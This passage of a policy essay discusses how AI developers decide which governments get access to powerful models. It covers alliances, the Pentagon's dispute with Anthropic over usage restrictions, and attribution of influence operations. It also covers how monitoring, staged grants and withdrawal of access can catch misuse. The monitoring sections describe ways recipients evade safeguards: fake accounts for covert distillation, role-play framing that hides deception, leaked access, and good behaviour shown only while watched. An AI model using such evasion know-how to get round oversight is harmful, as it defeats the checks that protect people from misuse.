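Supporters of favouring allies argue that a government helping to develop or regulate a powerful cyber model owes its citizens protection, and that allies' hospitals, ports and military networks are often connected to its own. Allies also share intelligence and depend on each other, which gives the grantor ways to respond to misuse that it lacks against a rival. On this view, refusing Estonia a defensive tool because of some old covert campaign would mainly help whoever wants to attack Estonia. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports an argument by Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, that allies can use every capability available to adversaries if they move first.

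But allies do deceive one another's publics. The Philippines has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and the Pentagon ran the vaccine campaign there partly to keep the country on its side. Stoic's campaign targeted lawmakers in the United States, Israel's most important supporter.

Alliances can also change faster than a state's conduct. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the US administration was restricting allies' access to the best models while signing AI supply chain agreements with them. It concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". Kerry thinks such treatment pushes allies to treat the United States as an adversary in return. He reports that 46 countries have put public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI, which American companies could not monitor or cut off.

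Alliance matters to the decision because the gatekeeper's country gains more when an ally uses a model well. In the threshold formula, an alliance raises the benefit but does not change the chance of misuse. If the harm of misuse is four times the usual benefit, and the benefit doubles because the recipient is an ally, the chance of misuse that justifies refusal rises from 20 per cent to 2/(2 + 4), or 33 per cent. In the earlier invented example, the state with a documented operation had a 43 per cent chance of misuse, so it would still be refused even if it were an ally.

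Applying the alliance standard openly would at least make clear whose security it serves. That may be awkward for a private company that sells worldwide, because its customers and the people a misused model could harm live in many countries. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help shape controls so that all of them apply "similar standards". Anthropic has since attributed the Deadshot operation to UAE officials, which would count against Sharaf's government if those standards covered conduct.

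### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's refusal to meet all of the Pentagon's demands is the best-documented case of a gatekeeper judging its own government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While these terms were in force, the department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

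That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling the company a danger with treating it as indispensable.

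Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and told him "I think we are very close here".

The department based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it under each law in a separate court. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the risk of interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department reaffirmed the designation in early June, and Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply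 chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained of not hearing about it sooner. The two courts then reached opposite conclusions.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, 2–1 |
| Law used for the designation | A defence procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
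| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for criticism and had no evidence that it would sabotage its models | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks |

By August the government no longer disputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. Judge Rita Lin found that the department's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. The government based this distrust largely on the company's statements to the press and criticism of official views on AI. Lin also noted that officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which made little sense if they feared sabotage.

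The Washington court was concerned with what Anthropic might do to future models. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson later dissented. At the hearing in May, she said she had seen no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

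The laws' different wording helps explain how both rulings can stand. A company can manipulate a product without being hostile, and Anthropic openly wanted Claude to stay out of two kinds of work. But the majority's reasoning could also cover any supplier that builds safeguards into a model. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

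Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the government's side that a military cannot depend on a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander may lose people if a model will not do a task in the middle of an operation. Elected officials, unlike a company's managers, are also answerable for military decisions. These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, which Judge Lin accepted it was free to do, but they don't justify stopping contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

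### What the dispute means for an equal standard

Anthropic judged the uses that the Pentagon asked for, apparently without considering the Pentagon's record of covert influence. That is a defensible way to treat any recipient. If Claude is too unreliable to choose whom to kill, that is true for every army, and the company doesn't need to decide which governments are trustworthy. The surveillance restriction is less even-handed because it protected only Americans. Anthropic's terms gave no such protection to a Filipino whom the US military wanted to monitor.

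The company has also been stricter with foreigners in general. Its ownership rule excludes Chinese-owned businesses, partly for fear of Chinese intelligence, while the company supplied American intelligence services directly. Someone who thinks democracy or alliance should count can defend this difference, but anyone who thinks only conduct should count would first have to compare what the two countries' services have done.

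The government treated disagreement as evidence of bad faith, a mistake that a gatekeeper could easily repeat. It had a long record of Anthropic's conduct, including the 18-month vetting, and had not identified any supply-chain risk before March. The later evidence was mostly things the company had said openly. A gatekeeper learns where trouble may arise when a state argues over terms of use, but a state that plans to ignore the terms has every reason to sign them without complaint.

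The dispute also shows that a company can risk more by refusing its own government than by refusing an adversary. Anthropic would lose little by turning away an Iranian ministry. When it limited the Pentagon's use, it risked losing contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of Anthropic's evidence to the court. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that American companies will risk punishment whenever they refuse the Pentagon's demands if the Washington ruling stands. Few companies would then hold their own government to a standard that they apply to others.

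### Who compiles the record

AI companies that publish threat reports have commercial and national interests in whom they expose. They sell to governments, compete with Chinese developers and lobby for export rules. Anthropic traced none of the nine influence cases it described in September 2026 to the US government. That need not reflect bias, because Anthropic cannot see what the Department of War types into Claude on the department's own systems. Misuse there could not appear in Anthropic's reports, however honest the company is, so a gatekeeper should not treat the absence of American cases as evidence of American restraint.

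Social media companies have faced similar pressures. The Intercept reported in December 2022 that Twitter had given special protection in 2017 to a list of Arabic-language accounts at the US military's request. Some of these accounts later hid their connection to the military, and Twitter knew about them but left many up for years. People who serve a national interest usually believe they are serving a good cause, and Twitter's staff may have thought they were helping to fight terrorism.

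Researchers depend on their funders and data providers. Graphika has received research money from the US Defense Department, yet it helped expose the pro-Western network. Financial ties are therefore a reason to check a finding rather than dismiss it. A Chinese state agency has an obvious motive when it reports on American operations, but its report should also be checked because it may contain logs or documents that others can verify.

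A finding deserves extra weight when it goes against the interests of whoever made it. Meta gained nothing commercially by linking a network to its own country's military, and the Pentagon embarrassed itself with its admission to Manila. When an American company accuses a rival state, a gatekeeper should look for confirmation from someone with different loyalties, such as a researcher in a country with no stake in the dispute.

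### A neutral assessor

Several people have proposed giving such judgements to a body that no single government controls. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, proposed an international consortium of technical experts to attribute major cyberattacks, and argued that governments should have no formal role in it. They thought its findings would be more credible than those of a government accusing its enemy. For AI, Kerry instead suggests safety reviews through the existing international network of government safety institutes.

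That network would be a poor judge of states. Its members test models rather than states, most members are governments friendly to the United States, and China does not belong. Britain's institute briefly lost early access to American models in 2026 because Washington wanted access first, so even a technically excellent member can depend on the goodwill of a government it might have to assess. An assessor needs its own funding and a right to see evidence that the companies hold.

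The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows that an international body can sometimes name a guilty state. A joint OPCW-UN inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. The next year the OPCW's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let its staff identify those responsible. In 2020 investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The majority could do this because no state had a veto. But Syria had also signed a treaty banning such attacks, and no comparable treaty bans covert influence in general.

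An assessor of information operations would therefore do better to publish factual findings than verdicts on trustworthiness. For each operation, it could report which agency was responsible, how strong the evidence is, whom it harmed, and what the government did after the operation was exposed. Gatekeepers would still make their own decisions, but they would start from the same facts and have to explain why they treated similar cases differently.

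Companies could adopt one part of this without waiting for a new institution. Before judging a case, staff could remove the names of the countries and rate how serious the conduct was. A reviewer might read that a military had run 300 false accounts to discredit the first vaccine available in a friendly country, and have to rate that before learning whose military it was. Experienced reviewers would recognise the most famous cases, and the languages and targets would reveal the country in others. Even so, if the ratings with and without names differed widely, a company would know that it was judging the country as well as the conduct.

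## Can monitoring and the power to cut off access make up for doubt about a recipient?

A gatekeeper that can't tell whether a recipient is trustworthy can grant a little access, watch what the recipient does, grant more if all goes well, and withdraw access if the recipient breaks the terms.

With harm at four times the benefit, the threshold formula put the line for refusal at a 20 per cent chance of misuse. If monitoring lets the supplier stop misuse after a quarter of the harm, the remaining harm only equals the benefit, so the line moves to 50 per cent. The state with a documented covert operation, at 43 per cent, would then get access, even though the supplier trusts it no more than before. This result depends on how much harm a recipient can do before the supplier notices.

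### What a supplier can see

A supplier that runs a model on its own servers can record each request, the reply, and the account that sent the request. Programs called classifiers screen requests for forbidden uses and can block those requests at once. Investigators then look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together. It can also require users to prove their identity to keep access.

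Misuse is often hard to detect from a single conversation. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no individual exchange showed the deception.

Scientific work is harder still to judge. Anthropic also describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes, though the same work could produce poisons. Its classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they are meant to keep known biological weapons from novices. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer frontier biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. So a company that monitors on a very large scale doesn't think screening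 requests can replace knowing who sends them.

Misuse is easier to recognise if the recipient has a narrow task. A hospital group that gets a cyber model to test its own networks can give the supplier a list of them, and the supplier can flag any request aimed elsewhere. The supplier has no such list for an intelligence service with a general licence. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. Two of the seven risks it lists are stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose, and an expiry date addresses the second even if nobody is monitoring.

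Detection also has to be fast. Anthropic describes criminals who used one stolen login token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In a related case, attackers spent roughly three weeks using an AI access key stolen from one victim to attack others. A supplier that read its logs once a week would not have noticed the first attack until it was over. The second shows that someone else may be using an honest recipient's account.

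### Building a record through small grants

Small grants of access give the gatekeeper evidence about whether a recipient would misuse a powerful model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fifth of applicants would misuse one. In any year, 30 per cent of these would noticeably break the terms of a smaller grant, as would 1 per cent of the others, through carelessness. After one year without a noticeable breach, the chance that an applicant would misuse the powerful model falls from 20 per cent to 15, and after five such years it falls to about 4.

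A patient misuser will behave until it gets something worth abusing. If half of would-be misusers are patient, five years without a violation lower the chance that a recipient is a would-be misuser only to 13 per cent.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that distrustful states can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a two-round version of his model. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and neither knows whether the other is benign or hostile.

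| Outcome for a player | Payoff if benign | Payoff if hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats a partner who cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates and the partner cheats | −1 | −1 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |

The first round can be played for smaller stakes than the second. If the first-round stakes are very small, a hostile player may cooperate too, since it gives up little and may get to cheat a trusting partner later. If they are too large, even a benign player won't risk cooperating. In between, only benign players cooperate, so cooperation identifies them. With these payoffs and a 20 per cent chance that the partner is benign, this middle range is 0.4 to about 0.67 times the second-round stakes. With a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.2 to 0.25. In theory such a range always exists, because both types lose equally from being cheated but only the hostile type prefers cheating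 to cooperation.

A first grant of access should be tempting enough that a misuser would rather abuse it now than wait, but small enough that the supplier can bear the damage. Five years of translation work without misuse reveal little about what a state would do with a cyber model, and the supplier would learn more by letting the state use one for a month on its own networks only. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, there may be no suitable first grant, because any access tempting enough to expose a misuser would be too dangerous.

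When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, middling stakes did work best, but the effect was far smaller than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, though under Kydd's theory it need not. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but a gatekeeper should probably expect a successful trial to reduce doubt about a recipient less than the theory predicts, especially if the recipient is a rival.

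Monitoring also makes the trial less revealing, because a recipient that knows the supplier reads its requests has a good reason to behave, whatever its intentions. That is fine while the monitoring continues, but good behavior under monitoring is poor evidence for moving the same recipient to a network where the supplier sees nothing.

### Costly and cheap undertakings

A commitment shows good faith if a recipient planning misuse would lose more by making it than an honest recipient would. Expense alone isn't enough, because a rich state that plans to misuse a model can pay the licence fee as easily as any other. Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. A government that meant to attack western Europe would have lost much more from the cut than one that only wanted to be safe.

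A recipient that plans to misuse a model can easily sign terms of use or promise to act responsibly. It would find it harder to let the supplier inspect logs from the first day, to confine access to one agency, or to accept that a specified breach by that agency will end access for the whole government. An honest hospital-security team gives up little by agreeing to these conditions.

A state's public statements may deserve some weight. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) presents a model in which states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative public stance, because hiding hostile plans behind one is a burden. But a state that already runs covert programmes has taken on most of that burden, so its public support for limits on hacking should count only slightly in favour of giving it AI access.

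The US government accepted undertakings of this kind from Anthropic itself. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the letter that lifted the export controls on 30 June relied on the company's commitments to look for and report security risks, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, which gave Anthropic, having just been under them, a reason to keep its commitments.

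### Why governments resist being watched

An agency's requests can reveal its targets, its methods and the gaps in its knowledge. Anthropic reported in September that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. Through these requests, Anthropic saw camera footage that a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was using to follow one person. It also saw working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic shares intelligence from such investigations with authorities when it thinks this is appropriate. Any foreign agency that reads the report has a reason to keep its work away from an American supplier, even if it intends no misuse.

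A refusal to be monitored is weak evidence against an intelligence service, because honest and dishonest services would both refuse. It is stronger evidence against a water company, which has fewer secrets to protect.

Governments can object to a domestic supplier too. Anthropic says American defence and security agencies use Claude for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon complained that the company was inappropriately involving itself in how the military could use its technology in sensitive operations. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

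Testing protects the customer from the supplier, but it doesn't help the supplier detect misuse. On a classified network, the supplier cannot spot a stolen account or stop an operation halfway. It also learns nothing that would help it decide on the next request, so five years of use there may add almost nothing to the recipient's record. The supplier can still train the model to refuse some tasks, and it can withhold the next version. Withholding it is a slow penalty, but it matters while models improve this quickly.

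As a compromise, the government could keep the logs on its own network and let a security-cleared inspector from outside the agency read them. The supplier would not see any secrets in the logs. It would still have to judge whether the inspector was independent, but that is somewhat easier to check than whether the agency can be trusted.

### Users whom nobody approved

Monitoring can also fail because unauthorized people gain access. On the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat group began using it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used the model continuously, though not for attacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended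 beyond a supplier's environment, according to The Next Web.

Checking the recipients' past conduct would not have prevented this, because the weak point was one of Anthropic's own contractors. Monitoring had also not ended the access by the time of the report. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but the incident doesn't show that.

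More recipients mean more people to watch. Later that month, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, and they also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own use.

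Public services are much harder to guard. Anthropic bars users in China, Russia and Iran, yet some keep getting in through resellers and false accounts. Most of these users may be harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But one user was planning research that could have made bird-flu viruses spread more easily among mammals.

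The largest known breaches of Anthropic's terms involve distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Developers often legitimately distill their own models. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies covertly distilled Claude without permission, and it gives figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
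| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 false accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Closing an account also doesn't recover what its user has already copied, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers.

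The controls did have some effect. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities because of the model's safeguards and turned to models with weaker ones. The bird-flu researcher got only limited help, from Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were never public. Limiting access to a short list of identified users seems to protect a model better than monitoring everyone who signs up, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed.

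On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies they named, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed it, so the evidence bears more on the companies than on the state.

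China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge. Its *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) states that the charge has no factual or legal basis, and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry accused some American companies of abusing their market position through unfair terms such as broad geographic restrictions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* points out that the ministry had answered an earlier accusation in July in much the same way, denying the copying and also defending it as common practice.

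According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as anyone knew, the companies had answered the specific allegations. It adds that distillation is not obviously illegal, and that American developers face lawsuits over training on other people's material. Those are fair points about the law and hypocrisy, but the use of false accounts matters more to a gatekeeper. A company that uses them has shown how it treats terms it dislikes, even if the terms are unfair. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so outsiders should check its evidence as they would any other attribution.

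### What happens when access ends

The power to withdraw access deters misuse only if losing the model would hurt the recipient. In Mali, a consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to build a system that compiled files on people from mobile-phone data. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but the government ran the system on its own computers with other models, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Losing a restricted model would hurt more, as long as nothing comparable is available elsewhere.

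If recipients depend on a model, suddenly withdrawing it can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of the US directive of 12 June. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. Customers could still use less powerful Claude models, but a security team halfway through repairing a hospital's software would have had to finish with a weaker tool or wait. Fable returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

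Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the directive confirmed European fears that Washington had a "kill switch". Three days after the directive, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off a step towards normalising such interruptions of foreign services, and argued for more European autonomy. Politicians in Britain, Canada and the Netherlands reacted similarly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Foreign governments can build national models or adopt open-weight ones, which no foreign supplier can switch off. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that Chinese models already do most of what Fable 5 does.

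Arbitrary withdrawal also weakens the incentive to behave. A recipient that keeps to the terms but has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access for political reasons can expect about 20 years of use. If the chance is 30 per cent, it can expect only about three, and a misuse worth five years of access becomes worth losing access for. This is another reason to specify in advance which breaches end access, which the exemption for India did not do. For any other withdrawal, the supplier should give notice or leave a weaker model running, though it can still suspend an account at once when it sees an attack under way.

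### Where monitoring can replace a good record

Monitoring can make up for most of the doubt about a recipient that uses a model on the supplier's servers for a narrow task the supplier can check. A supplier could let a power company with a doubtful owner and a rival state's civilian cyber-defence agency use a cyber model to test their own systems. The main remaining danger is that the recipient finds a flaw in software that other countries also use, and keeps it secret for use in an attack. The supplier can require the recipient to report such flaws to the software's maker within days. It can see in its logs which flaws the model found, so it can tell the maker itself if the recipient doesn't.

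The case for relying on monitoring is weaker when the supplier keeps no log of requests, or when requests arrive through another firm's platform. The gatekeeper then needs either a recipient with a better track record or someone else who can monitor the use. Monitoring cannot replace a good track record at all when the model runs on a classified network without an independent inspector, or when the recipient can download the weights. The relevant track record in those cases is how the recipient has used powerful tools when no outsider could see.

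For the most dangerous biological models, even good monitoring is not enough. If misuse would do 99 times as much harm as good use would bring benefit, and monitoring prevented three quarters of that harm, the chance of misuse above which the gatekeeper should refuse would rise from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. The state with a clean propaganda record in the invented example had a 12 per cent chance of misuse, so the gatekeeper would still have to refuse it. Preventing three quarters of the harm is probably too hopeful an assumption, since a recipient that has learned how to make a pathogen keeps the knowledge after the supplier closes its account.
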